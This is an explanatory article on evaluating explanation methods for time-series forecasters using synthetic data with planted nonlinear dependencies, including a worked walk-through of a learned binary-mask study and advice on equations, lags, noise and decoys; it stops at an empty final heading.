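# Testing explanation methods on time series with known nonlinear equations

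## What planted dependencies are and why they are used

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as a region's hourly electricity load. Neural networks and other models used to predict such series are too complicated to read directly. An explanation method finds which past values a model's prediction depends on. Its output may be wrong, and on real data nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Researchers therefore also test explanation methods on artificial series. They write the equations that generate the data, so they know every dependency in them and can count how many the method finds. A dependency written into an equation for this purpose is called a planted dependency.

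### A small example

Take four series called A, B, C and Y, and suppose the experimenter sets this rule for Y:

Y(t) = A(t − 3) × B(t − 5) + noise(t)

At each time step, the target series Y equals the value of A three steps earlier times the value of B five steps earlier, plus random noise. If A was 2 and B was −1.5 at those steps, Y is now −3 plus the noise. C is not in the equation. The number of time steps between a cause and its effect is the lag, so Y depends on A at lag 3 and on B at lag 5. The pairs (A, 3) and (B, 5) are the planted dependencies, and together they are the ground truth for Y.

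A forecaster is a model trained to predict the next value of the target series from a window of past values. If the window covers the last ten steps of all four series, including Y, the forecaster receives 40 numbers. An explanation method assigns each number an importance score, and the table of these scores, four series by ten lags, is the importance map. A perfect map for this example has high values in two cells and zeros in the other 38.

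The multiplication makes the dependency hard for linear models to detect. If A and B are independent random numbers that average zero, Y has no correlation with A at lag 3, because a high value of A raises Y when B is positive and lowers it just as much when B is negative. The same is true of B. A linear regression on the 40 inputs would find no relationship, although two of them together determine Y up to the noise. Elvira (2026) notes in the tutorial *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that vector autoregressions, the standard linear models for several series at once, have this limitation in general. Tests with nonlinear equations therefore need a forecaster that can learn nonlinear relations.

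### Why real data come without an answer key

In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) forecast the hourly load of the German grid operator TransnetBW a week ahead. Their forecaster's built-in explanation ranked the past load as the most important input, followed by the day of the week and the hour of the day. They also trained a standard neural forecaster with almost the same error and explained it with a widely used tool, the Permutation Explainer. This explanation put much more weight on the hour and the weekday and much less on the past load. Both explanations are believable, because last week's load contains the daily rhythm and a model can also rebuild that rhythm from the calendar. They may both be right, since they explain different forecasters. Hertel and colleagues had no ground truth for the real load,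 so they relied on domain knowledge.

Domain knowledge can mislead in either direction. A saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a prediction, may look sensible but have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some methods produced maps that depended neither on the model nor on the process that generated the data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which finds the outlines in a picture without using any model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these conclusions may come from the tasks chosen for the experiments more than from the methods. They agreed, however, that it is hard to get beyond inspecting maps by eye without ground truth for what a correct map looks like.

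A map may also look odd and be right. In the load data, the explanation suggested that the forecaster treats low load as normal for December and ordinary working days as the exception. Hertel and colleagues had not expected this, but the long Christmas holidays make it plausible. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) reports a stranger result for grocery sales. Across 40 series with a fair mix of promotion and non-promotion days, average importance was almost the same on both kinds of day in the typical series (a median ratio of 1.02). A weak reliance on promotions is quite credible here, even though a shop manager would suspect the explanation, because the forecaster was given only past promotions and not those in the days it was forecasting.

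More expertise would not necessarily settle such cases. Lawrence, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Data Generating Process to Evaluate Causal Discovery Techniques for Time Series Data*, point out that nobody can observe every relevant variable in a real system. When many series are highly correlated, it is often unclear whether an effect comes from one, several or all of them. The field's software reflects this shortage of ground truth. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), a review of packages for explaining models that classify time series, found only two that include ground truth, all of it from synthetic or predefined data.

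### The five steps of the test

1. Write the equations. The experimenter decides how many series there are, which of them enter the target's equation, at which lags, in what form and with how much noise. This fixes the ground truth before any model exists.
2. Generate the data. A program draws the random noise and computes the series one time step after another, for as many steps as the experimenter wants. Lawrence and colleagues automated both of these steps. Their generator draws a random graph of which series feed which others at which lags, assigns a function to each link and then adds noise, so that a method can face hundreds of different systems.
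3. Train a forecaster on one part of the data and measure its error on another. If A and B have variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, always predicting the average of Y gives a mean squared error of 1.25, and no forecaster can get below 0.25. A forecaster still close to 1.25 has not learned the product, and an explanation method cannot be blamed for failing to find it there.
4. Extract the dependencies. The experimenter runs the explanation method on the forecaster and turns the importance map into a list of series and lags. Importances are usually graded, so this takes a cut-off. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023), for instance, rescaled them to run from 0 to 100 and cut at 50, though it ended by recommending against the synthetic benchmarks it had used.
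5. Score the list against the ground truth.

In *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning*, Kurochkin (2020) carried out all five with lags of up to 270 steps.

On real data, the usual substitute for step 5 is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the forecast changes. The tester must then choose what to put in their place, and the result can depend on that choice. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, used planted data partly to avoid this choice, since comparing an explanation with the ground truth does not require altering any inputs.

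With generated data, researchers also know which inputs do not matter. Hertel and colleagues added two series of pure noise to an artificial load dataset. Their own forecaster's explanation and the Permutation Explainer effectively filtered out both series, while the two other methods in the comparison gave them some importance. On the real load data, researchers could have mistaken a similar error for a discovery.

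### Precision and recall

Precision and recall summarise the comparison in step 5. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that the experimenter planted, and recall is the share of planted dependencies that the method reported.

precision = planted pairs among those reported ÷ all reported pairs

recall = planted pairs among those reported ÷ all planted pairs

Suppose an explanation method reports the pairs (A, 3), (A, 4) and (C, 1) for the example above. Only (A, 3) is in the ground truth, so precision is 1/3. The method found one of the two pairs in the ground truth, so recall is 1/2. The pair (A, 4) has the right series and a lag that is off by one step, but under this strict count it is as wrong as (C, 1).

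Neither precision nor recall is enough to judge a method on its own. A method that reports all 40 cells has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/40, or 0.05. If a method reports only (A, 3), its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.5 because it misses the other planted dependency.

Scoring a method by the share of cells it classifies correctly rewards reporting nothing. A method that reports no pairs gets 38 of the 40 cells right, while the method with three reported pairs gets 37. Only two of the cells contain real links, and Lawrence and colleagues observe that absent links far outnumber real ones in a typical system too.

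### Explaining a model and discovering causes

Researchers use the same generated series to test explanations of a trained forecaster and to test causal discovery, which means inferring from data which series influence which, with or without a forecaster. Tan, Zanoria and colleagues (2026) tested a causal discovery method on generated data in *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation*. About 4.7% of the links their method reported were false, compared with 12.9% for an ordinary vector autoregression.

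The arithmetic is the same for causal discovery and for explaining a forecaster, but the right answer may differ. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that generated the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Causal discovery looks for the features that generated the data. An explanation of a forecaster is, strictly speaking, a claim about the features that influence its prediction, even if the forecaster relies on something spurious. The list of planted dependencies records what generated the data, so it can serve as the answer key for an explanation only to the extent that the forecaster learned to use those inputs and no others. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), which presents a software package for such tests, warns that a model may instead pick up an unintended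 artefact of the generator.

Zheng and colleagues built a test in which the inputs a forecaster uses can differ from those in the ground truth. They planted a short pulse in the input window that affected the target, then added a weaker and noisier copy of it elsewhere in the same series. The copy helps to predict the target, but they left it out of the ground truth. Their forecaster has a built-in mask that accurately shows what it uses, because apart from the general level, scale and seasonal pattern of the series, it can use only the inputs that the mask lets through. With a weak penalty on letting inputs through, the forecaster chose the copy, and its explanation scored between 0.09 and 0.36 on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5. With a stronger penalty, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.88. The low scores correctly showed that the forecaster was a poor guide to the equations,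 even though the explanation described the forecaster accurately.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether an explanation should reflect the model or the data depends on its use. The paper compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. One version credits only inputs that the model uses, while the other also credits inputs correlated with them. The first worked better for applicants whom a bank's model had refused a loan, because changing the inputs it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more. For a biological test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and planted a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The second version recovered more of the 40, because the trained model used only some of the genes in correlated groups. A method can therefore do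 worse on planted dependencies because it credits only the inputs that the model uses.

### Why a useful predictor need not be a cause

The classic test for influence between series is Granger causality, from 1969. One series Granger-causes a second if its past improves the prediction of the second, given the past of all the other measured series. Elvira stresses that, despite the name, this is a statement about prediction. In Elvira's example, breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, which do not affect each other. If nobody records breathing, a link between heart rate and blood pressure can appear in the data, even though changing the heart rate would not change the blood pressure.

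Lags make the mechanism easy to trace. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) describes a hidden series z that affects x two steps later and y four steps later. In the simplest version:

x(t) = z(t − 2) + noise

y(t) = z(t − 4) + noise

The value of x two steps ago is then z(t − 4) plus noise, and z(t − 4) drives y now. If z is random from one step to the next, x at lag 2 is the only useful input a forecaster has, so a good forecaster will rely on it. An explanation method that reports (x, 2) describes that forecaster correctly, but a causal discovery method that reports the same pair is wrong, because y is driven by z and not by x.

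A hidden series in the middle of a chain causes a less serious error. If x affects z and z affects y, a link from x to y appears when z is missing from the data. x does influence y, so the only mistake is to read the link as direct.

Inferring causes from predictions requires assuming, among other things, that the data include every relevant driver. An experimenter who writes the equations can satisfy this assumption or deliberately violate it. Lawrence and colleagues violated it by increasing the number of hidden series from 0 to 20 while keeping the number of observed series fixed. The hidden series affected all the causal discovery methods they compared.

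Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, measured how a hidden driver affects an explanation. Iyer generated store sales with known effects for price cuts, promotions and displays, and added swings in demand that were hidden from the forecaster. In one version of the data, merchants planned more promotions for weeks of high demand, as real merchants do. The forecaster calculates each forecast as a baseline plus the lift from the merchant's plans, so the stated lift is part of its own calculation. The explanations passed checks for stability, for the direction of price effects and for agreement with actual sales, but the stated lift was 1.33 to 1.40 times the true lift. When promotions fell at random, the ratio was 1.14 for one forecaster of the same kind.

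## One complete test, from equations to scores

Kurochkin wrote for engineers who run manufacturing processes with neural networks and need to know why a model made a particular decision. The 2020 study focused on causes that act after a long delay. Its forecasters and explanation method date from 2018 and 2019, so its scores are weak evidence of what current methods can do. It is still a useful worked example because it goes from written equations to scores and then applies the same procedure to real measurements.

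### The generated series

Kurochkin used two groups of artificial data: ten linear cases and a system of six nonlinear equations with lags of up to 270 steps. The nonlinear system ran for 100,000 time steps, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing.

Four of the series, X2 to X5, have 15 planted dependencies between them. Because each has only a few, recall moves in large jumps:

| Target series | Planted dependencies | Recall lost for each one missed |
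|---|---|---|
| X2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| X3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| X4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| X5 | 6 | 0.17 |

The equation for X4 contains a division, which became the study's best-known failure.

These few pairs are hard to find by luck. A window of six series and 270 lags has 1,620 cells, and only two of them are correct for X4. A method that picked cells at random would have a precision of about 0.001.

### Forecasters that reach far enough back

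Many forecasters cannot capture a dependency at lag 270. Kurochkin compared recurrent networks with temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which handle long delays differently.

A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and carries a summary of the past forward. During training, the correction for an error travels back through every step between the cause and its effect. If each step shrinks the correction by just 3%, about 0.03% of it is left after 270 steps, and the network hardly learns from it. *Data-Driven Temperature Modelling of Machine Tools by Neural Networks* (2025) describes both this problem and its opposite, where the correction grows far too large, as common in recurrent networks. A TCN avoids both because the correction passes through the network's layers rather than the time steps.

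Each layer of a TCN applies a filter, which is a weighted sum of a few past values. With a filter of width 3 and no gaps, every layer extends the network's reach by two steps, so a reach of 270 steps would take 135 layers. TCNs therefore leave gaps between the values that a filter combines and usually double the gap from one layer to the next. *Seasonal and Quantum-inspired Models for Neutron Monitor Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the formula for the reach R of a network whose filters have width k:

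R = 1 + (k − 1) × (sum of the gaps in all layers)

With filters of width 3 and gaps of 1, 2, 4 and so on, seven layers reach 255 steps and eight reach 511. The seven-layer network cannot use an input at lag 270, so no explanation method could find that dependency in it. Many TCNs apply two filters in each layer, which almost doubles the reach, so an experimenter has to calculate the reach of the exact design.

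Kurochkin's default TCN comes from Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*. They found that a simple convolutional network outperformed standard recurrent ones on a wide range of tasks and used a longer stretch of the past. Kurochkin tested four TCN variants on the nonlinear equations, including a stacked version.

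### The learned binary mask

Kurochkin used a learned binary mask to find out which inputs a trained forecaster relied on. The mask is a table of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of series and lag. Multiplying the input window by the mask keeps the inputs marked one and sets the rest to zero.

The idea comes from Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*. Their network used 398 kinds of measurement and treatment to estimate the risk of death for children in intensive care. They wanted a mask of only zeros and ones because fractions make no sense for many medical records, such as whether a patient had a chest X-ray. They looked for the smallest set of inputs whose removal reduced the predicted risk to zero.

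Kurochkin reversed the goal. The mask should remove as many inputs as possible while leaving the forecast almost unchanged, so the remaining inputs are the explanation.

The difference matters for nonlinear equations. In the earlier example, Y is the product of A at lag 3 and B at lag 5. Removing A alone brings the forecast to zero, so a mask of the kind Ho and colleagues used need not mark B, and its recall would then be 0.5. A mask that must preserve the forecast has to keep both.

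**The soft mask.** Even the small example, with its 40 inputs, has about a trillion possible tables of zeros and ones, too many for a computer to search easily. The method therefore starts with a soft mask, whose entries can be any number between 0 and 1. It improves the mask in small steps, using the same technique that trains neural networks, while keeping the forecaster fixed.

Ho and colleagues started with every mask entry at one. Starting near zero would be risky for a product of two inputs, A and B. If the mask blocks both, letting a little of either through changes nothing while the other is blocked, so the procedure gets no signal that the two act jointly.

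**The loss.** The method adjusts the entries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For a mask that preserves the forecast, the loss can take this form:

loss = (forecast with mask − original forecast)² + λ₁ × (sum of all entries) + λ₂ × (penalty for entries between 0 and 1)

The first term penalizes any change in the forecast. The second is a sparsity penalty for every input that the mask keeps. The third pushes the mask's entries towards 0 or 1, so that rounding them later changes little. For this term, Ho and colleagues used a penalty that is about 0.11 for an entry of 0.9 and 0.51 for an entry of 0.6. The experimenter chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

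Suppose A was 2, B was −1.5, λ₁ is 0.01 and the forecaster has learned the product perfectly. The original forecast is then −3. A mask that keeps all 40 inputs leaves the forecast unchanged and has a loss of 0.40. An empty mask changes the forecast to 0 and has a loss of 9. A mask that keeps only the two correct inputs also leaves the forecast unchanged and has the lowest loss of the three, 0.02.

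**The threshold search.** The soft mask still has to become a table of zeros and ones. The method tries several cut-offs, sets every entry above the cut-off to one and the rest to zero, and checks the forecast again. Suppose the soft mask ended with 0.93 for A at lag 3, 0.88 for B at lag 5, 0.35 for A at lag 4 and almost nothing elsewhere:

| Cut-off | Inputs kept | Forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
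| 0.9 | (A, 3) | 0 | 9.01 |
| 0.5 | (A, 3), (B, 5) | −3 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | (A, 3), (B, 5), (A, 4) | −3 | 0.03 |

The search would choose 0.5, because at 0.9 it would drop an input that the forecast depends on, and at 0.2 it would keep one that has no effect.

Each 1 in the final table stands for a series and a lag. Here the mask's 1s give the list (A, 3) and (B, 5), which the experimenter can compare directly with the ground truth.

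A mask fitted to a single window can miss a real dependency. If A were 0.2 and B 0.3, the forecast would be 0.06. Removing both inputs would then add a squared error of 0.0036, less than the 0.02 penalty for keeping them, so the mask would keep neither. Over many windows, with A and B at variance 1, removing them adds an average squared error of 1, so a mask fitted to all the windows together would keep both.

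Ho and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps for fitting each soft mask, while Kurochkin used 20. With so few steps, some mask entries may still be changing when the fitting stops, so the result depends more on the threshold search.

### Results on the linear cases

In the ten linear cases, almost none of the planted dependencies were found with the recurrent networks. The default TCN did better, with an average recall of about 0.29. The stacked TCN reached an average recall of about 0.73 and an average precision of about 0.96. Nearly all the dependencies reported for the stacked TCN were correct, but about a quarter of those Kurochkin had planted were missing.

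The explanation method was the same throughout, so the large differences come from the forecasters. The poor result for recurrent networks is consistent with the vanishing training signal, but low recall on its own could mean either that the network failed to learn a dependency or that the mask failed to find it.

### Results on the nonlinear equations

The ranking did not carry over to the nonlinear system. The stacked TCN, the best forecaster on the linear cases, scored zero on X2, which has four planted dependencies, while the other three variants solved it.

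Because there are only four target series, a recall of zero on one of them lowers the average by as much as 0.25. Such a failure may also be an accident of a single training run, since a neural network starts from random values and training can produce a different model each time.

On X4, all four variants had a recall of 0.5 because the mask recovered one of the two planted dependencies and missed the division. Chance is a less likely explanation here, since four different networks got the same score. But all four results come from applying the same explanation method to the same dependency in the same equation, so they show only that this division was hard to detect with this procedure. Testing whether division is hard to detect in general would take more equations, with other lags and other ranges of divisor values.

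### The trial on real temperatures

Kurochkin then applied the method to indoor temperatures from a house fitted with sensors. The public dataset, *SML2010* (Romeu-Guallart and Zamora-Martinez, 2014), covers about 40 days in 4,137 rows, each a 15-minute average. Its 24 columns include the temperature, humidity, lighting and carbon dioxide level in two rooms, and the weather outside.

Kurochkin ran the procedure from three sets of starting values and got three different maps of what the temperature depended on. Without ground truth, Kurochkin could not tell which, if any, was right.

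Such disagreement is likely with this dataset. It records total solar radiation and the sunlight on the west, east and south sides of the house, and all four measurements rise and fall with the sun. Outdoor temperature does too, with some delay. Equally accurate forecasters could therefore rely on different columns, as may have happened with the electricity load, and leave an engineer with three different answers about what heats the room.

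The amount of data may also matter. The nonlinear system had about 24 times as many time steps. At 15 minutes per step, a lag of 270 steps is almost three days, and the record contains only 15 separate stretches of that length, so a forecaster has little chance of telling a real three-day delay from a coincidence.

### How much the scores can bear

Kurochkin reported single values without error bars. The temperature trial showed that the starting values can change the map, so the synthetic scores may also vary from run to run. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how often the stacked TCN would fail on X2, or how much of the gap between two variants is chance. Because the data are generated, an experimenter can easily draw new noise, retrain each forecaster and report the spread of the scores.

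The results also depend strongly on the penalties. In the product example, the loss is 2 × λ₁ for the correct mask and 9 for the empty one, so the method reports both dependencies when λ₁ is below 4.5 and neither when it is above. Weaker dependencies disappear at much lower values. Ho and colleagues set their penalties by trial and error and judged the masks by eye. With generated data, an experimenter can pick the penalties that best match the ground truth, but the score then overstates how well the method would do on real data, where there is no ground truth to tune against. Tuning on one set of equations and scoring on another avoids this.

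A zero in the precision column of Kurochkin's table may mean that every pair the method reported was wrong, or that it reported no pairs. In the second case precision is undefined, because its formula divides by zero, but software often records it as 0. The precision function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does this by default and gives a warning, according to its manual page, *sklearn.metrics.precision score*. The user can instead have it return 1 or leave such cases out of the average.

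An engineer would care about the difference, since a list of false causes can lead to a bad decision in a way that an empty list cannot. How empty lists are scored also affects averages. If nine cases have a precision of 1 and the tenth has an empty list, the average is 0.9 when the empty list counts as zero and 1 when it is left out. Reporting the number of pairs next to each score would show which scores come from empty lists.

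No one appears to have published a rerun of the study, but two 2026 papers on masks change parts of the method that caused problems here.

Zheng and colleagues train their built-in mask together with the forecaster, so it needs no separate fitting for each window and no later threshold search. The user sets how many pieces of the input the mask may keep, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. Each piece is a run of consecutive time steps in one series, so the mask identifies a range of lags rather than an exact lag. Scoring it against a list of single lags would require an extra rule for what counts as a match.

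*The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) keeps the forecaster fixed, as Kurochkin did, and fits a soft mask with the same two kinds of penalty. It aims to improve the predictions, so its loss compares the masked forecast with the actual values, whereas Kurochkin's mask had to reproduce the original forecast, including its errors. If a forecaster relies on a misleading input, a mask fitted to the actual values may remove that input, even though an explanation of the forecaster should keep it.

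## Choosing the equations, lags and noise, and checking for shortcuts

The score in a planted test depends on the equations as well as on the method. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, ran the causal discovery method DYNOTEARS on two sets of generated series. They combined precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

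DYNOTEARS scored 0.99 out of 1 on linear equations, but 0.21 on equations with sines, cosines, squares and cubes, plus a seasonal pattern. The networks of links also differed, so the form of the equations may not explain the whole gap. Reporting only one of these scores would still misrepresent the method.

### Four generators

An experimenter can write the equations by hand, as Kurochkin did, or start from published software.

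*TimeGraph* (Ferdous, Hossain and Gani, 2025) provides scripts for systems of up to eight series with lags of up to 4 steps. The equations are linear, polynomial or trigonometric, and the trigonometric ones include a trend and a seasonal pattern that repeats every 12 steps. Each dataset has versions with and without a hidden series that drives some of the others, so a researcher can measure how much the hidden series worsens a method's results. But each script fixes one combination of properties, so changing only the noise requires editing the code.

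Ferdous and Gani wrote a second toolkit, DTCD, to remove that limitation. It has separate settings for the network of links, the form of the equations, the noise and the pattern of missing values. An experimenter can change one property while keeping the same network, weights and random draws, so any difference in the score comes from that property.

Baer's package xaitimesynth is for testing classifiers. It adds a pattern, such as a pulse, to background noise and records which stretch of the series contains it. The pattern determines the class, so the ground truth is a position in the series rather than a lag in an equation.

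The benchmark of Zheng and colleagues is for forecasting models. The model receives 96 steps of four series and predicts the next 24. Each series has a 50% chance of containing a planted event, either a 6-step pulse or a 24-step ramp, that changes the values that follow.

| Generator | What the experimenter plants | Ground truth | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGraph, by Ferdous and colleagues | Links at fixed lags | Series and lags | Comparing ready-made difficulties |
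| DTCD, by Ferdous and Gani | Links at fixed lags or within one time step | Series and lags | Changing one property at a time |
| xaitimesynth, by Baer | A pattern that determines the class | A stretch of time | Explaining classifiers |
| The benchmark of Zheng and colleagues | A pulse or ramp that changes the future | Time steps in each window | Explaining forecasters |

Ferdous and Gani tried maximum lags only up to 12, so a test with lags as long as Kurochkin's would have to go well beyond the published settings.

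### How many series, and which to link

A small system is easy to check by hand and quick to train on, but it has so few links that finding or missing one changes recall a lot, as in Kurochkin's test. A large system gives a method more chances to report something false. Many small systems are often better than one large one, because they give a steadier average and each can still be inspected. The main DTCD benchmark uses nine networks of four, six or eight series, with about as many links as series.

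The experimenter can draw the links at random, which protects against a choice that favors one method, or by hand, which guarantees that the system contains particular difficulties. For example, a chain in which Z drives X and X drives Y tests whether a method reports Z as a direct cause of Y. In the DTCD benchmark, about two-thirds of the links that a simple Granger test reported were false. Ferdous and Gani say this is because the test cannot tell direct causes from indirect ones.

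The choice of links can even reverse the ranking of two methods. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compared two causal discovery methods, FLOP and DirectLiNGAM, on networks of 50 variables without time lags. FLOP made fewer errors on random networks, although the data satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, but DirectLiNGAM did better on chains. FLOP finds which variables are linked but cannot always determine the direction of a link. The pattern of links determines most directions in a random network, but in a chain it leaves 50 possible sets of directions that FLOP cannot tell apart.

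### Lags, and why periodic drivers blur them

Short lags need less data and a smaller window. Long lags test whether the forecaster uses inputs from far enough back, but they also enlarge the importance map, so there are more cells that could be wrongly marked as important. Nobody can recover a lag, short or long, unless the driving series' values at that lag differ from its values at other lags.

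A sine wave does not. Suppose A(t) = sin(t/2), which repeats about every 12.6 steps, and

Y(t) = A(t − 3) + noise(t)

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest possible mean squared error is then 0.25, and always predicting the average gives 0.75. A forecaster that looks at a single wrong lag, a whole number of cycles away or nearly so, does almost as well as one that uses the right lag:

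| Lag used | Correlation with A at lag 3 | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.273 |
| 28 | 0.998 | 0.252 |

With two wrong lags the loss disappears completely, because for this wave

A(t − 3) = 1.755 × A(t − 4) − A(t − 5)

apart from rounding in the number 1.755. Any other two lags would work as well, with different weights. A forecaster that uses lags 4 and 5 is as accurate as one that uses lag 3. An explanation that reports those two lags describes it correctly, but has a precision and a recall of zero. More data would not help.

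The experimenter can fix this by adding fresh random noise to the driving series at every step. If the noise has the same variance as the wave, 0.5, the correlation between lags 3 and 16 drops from 0.98 to 0.49. A forecaster limited to lag 16 then has an error of about 1.01, compared with 0.25 for one that uses lag 3.

Slowly changing series cause a milder version of the problem. If each value of A is 0.95 times the last one plus noise, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, and a method can easily get the lag wrong by a step or two. Independent random numbers make the lag easiest to identify but look least like real measurements. It makes sense to test on independent numbers first and then make the series smoother, to see when the method starts to confuse neighbouring lags.

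Seasonal patterns also make explanations harder to check. DTCD adds them after computing the equations, so the list of planted links stays the same. That works for causal discovery, but a forecaster also has to predict the seasonal part, and may do so using past values that are not on the list.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by adding a 24-step cycle that continues into the future and giving their forecaster each window's starting position in the cycle. The forecaster learns the cycle separately, so the mask only has to account for departures from it. When they removed the learned cycle, the explanation's score on pulses fell from 0.876 to 0.631, where 0.5 is chance, because the mask used its limited allowance on the repeating pattern.

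### The form of the equations

Linear equations are a good starting point because almost any method should handle them. If a method fails on them, the cause is probably a programming error, too little data or a badly trained forecaster. Adding products, squares and divisions then tests what the method can do beyond the linear case. In one comparison by Ferdous and colleagues, the causal discovery method PCMCI+ found every planted link in a linear system, with no false links, but found none of the planted links in a polynomial system with the same type of noise. Each result comes from one dataset of 500 steps.

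Nonlinear equations vary widely in difficulty. DTCD's standard nonlinear variant takes the square root of each value's magnitude and keeps the sign, so a higher input always gives a higher output. DYNOTEARS, which fits only linear relations, scored 0.99 on this variant and 0.88 when a sine replaced the square root. Squares are harder for a linear method when the input is symmetric around zero. Inputs of 2 and −2 both give 4, for example, so the best-fitting straight line is flat.

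DTCD can also use a small random neural network as the equation. This gives great variety, but the experimenter can no longer easily see how much each input matters. A written formula makes it easier to set how strongly each term affects the target, which influences how easily a method can find that term.

### Noise

A test with no noise in the target's equation is unrealistically easy in some respects, but too much noise hides the planted terms. The type of noise also matters. TimeGraph offers normally distributed noise and heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces extreme values. On the linear system, the precision and recall of PCMCI+ both fell from 1 to 0.67 with heavy-tailed noise, though each figure comes from only one dataset.

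Measurement error, which an experimenter adds to the recorded values afterwards, can instead change which series the best forecaster uses. Suppose Y depends on the true value of A, but the forecaster receives A only with an error. A second series that contains another imperfect reading of A improves the forecast, because averaging the two readings cancels part of the error. The best forecaster uses both series, although only A is in the equation, so the planted list is no longer the right answer when explaining that forecaster.

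### Stability over time

Many systems contain feedback, so a small change in a weight can make their values grow without limit. If each value of X is 0.9 times the last plus noise of variance 1, the variance of X settles at about 5.3. With 1.1 instead of 0.9, a disturbance grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. For linear systems, DTCD calculates the overall growth rate in advance and rejects weights that bring it too close to 1.

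Nonlinear systems need a trial run because their values can grow very large. When Ferdous and Gani used an equation that squares each value and keeps its sign, some series reached values of up to 90 million within 1,000 steps. A few such values dominate any average error, so the test ends up measuring how software handles huge numbers. Discarding the first part of each series is also wise, because the arbitrary starting values still affect it.

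Real systems change over time, which is a reason to include some change in the test. Gradual drift in the weights made little difference to the eight causal discovery methods in the DTCD benchmark. But if a link appears or disappears halfway through the series, the experimenter needs a separate ground truth for each period. Trends create another problem, because two unrelated series that both rise steadily will help predict each other if the forecaster has no better way of tracking time.

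### Decoys

A decoy is an input that looks useful but does not belong in a correct explanation. Pure noise, which Hertel and colleagues used, is the easiest kind to reject. Zheng and colleagues mixed waves of random length into the input window but not the future, so the waves look as structured as a real signal without affecting the target. An indirect cause, such as Z in the chain from Z to X to Y, is harder to reject because it correlates with the target.

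A noisy copy of the true cause is harder still, and the experimenter has to choose how noisy to make it. Suppose A has variance 1 and Y is A at lag 3 plus noise of variance 0.25. If the copy has extra noise of variance 1, a forecaster that uses it in place of A has a mean squared error of 0.75 instead of 0.25, which is a strong reason to prefer A. With extra noise of variance 0.01, the error is only 0.26, and the trained model may use either series. With an exact copy, the error would be 0.25 for both, so there would be no basis for preferring A.

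In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the noisy copy also lowered the explanation score of PatchDecomp, a forecaster that adds up separate contributions from pieces of the input. Its score fell from 0.900 on plain pulses to 0.815, while the score of their own forecaster fell from 0.912 to 0.878. They say that PatchDecomp used the copy, so its explanation may still have been accurate.

The ground truth should include only what the target needs. In the ramp version of the benchmark, the future depends on how far the ramp rises, but the ground truth marks all 24 of the ramp's steps. A forecaster could estimate the rise from a few of them, and a correct explanation of that forecaster would then leave out most of the marked steps. No method scored above 0.689.

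### Identifiability

A planted structure is identifiable if some method could recover it from enough data under stated assumptions. The lag in the sine-wave example is not identifiable, because different sets of lags give exactly the same predictions. The product of A and B in the small example at the start is identifiable, although linear regression cannot find it. A low score is informative about a method only if the planted structure is identifiable.

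Links within a single time step are a common source of trouble. Take two systems with normally distributed noise:

- X has variance 1, and Y = X + noise of variance 1.
- Y has variance 2, and X = 0.5 × Y + noise of variance 0.5.

In both cases, X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. If the data are normally distributed with an average of zero, these three numbers fully determine the joint distribution of X and Y, so no amount of data can show whether X drives Y or Y drives X.

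Ferdous and Gani set out which links are identifiable in linear systems, assuming among other things that no relevant series is hidden. With normally distributed noise, the lagged links are identifiable, but the direction of some links within a time step is not. If at most one of the noise terms is normally distributed, all the links are identifiable. They don't guarantee this for DTCD's standard nonlinear variant, so a link missed there may be unidentifiable rather than a failure of the method.

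When testing explanations of forecasters, it is simplest to leave out links between variables at the same time step. Suppose Y(t) depends on X(t), and X(t) depends on Z(t − 2). A forecaster that is given only past values cannot use X(t), so it will use Z at lag 2. The explanation should then include (Z, 2), which does not appear in the equation for Y.

An experimenter can also check identifiability by removing one planted input from the window, retraining the forecaster and comparing the errors. If the error does not rise, the other inputs can replace the missing one, and no explanation method can be expected to single it out. The test can miss a problem if the forecaster is poor, so it works best with the strongest forecaster available.

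### Shortcuts that need no understanding of the model

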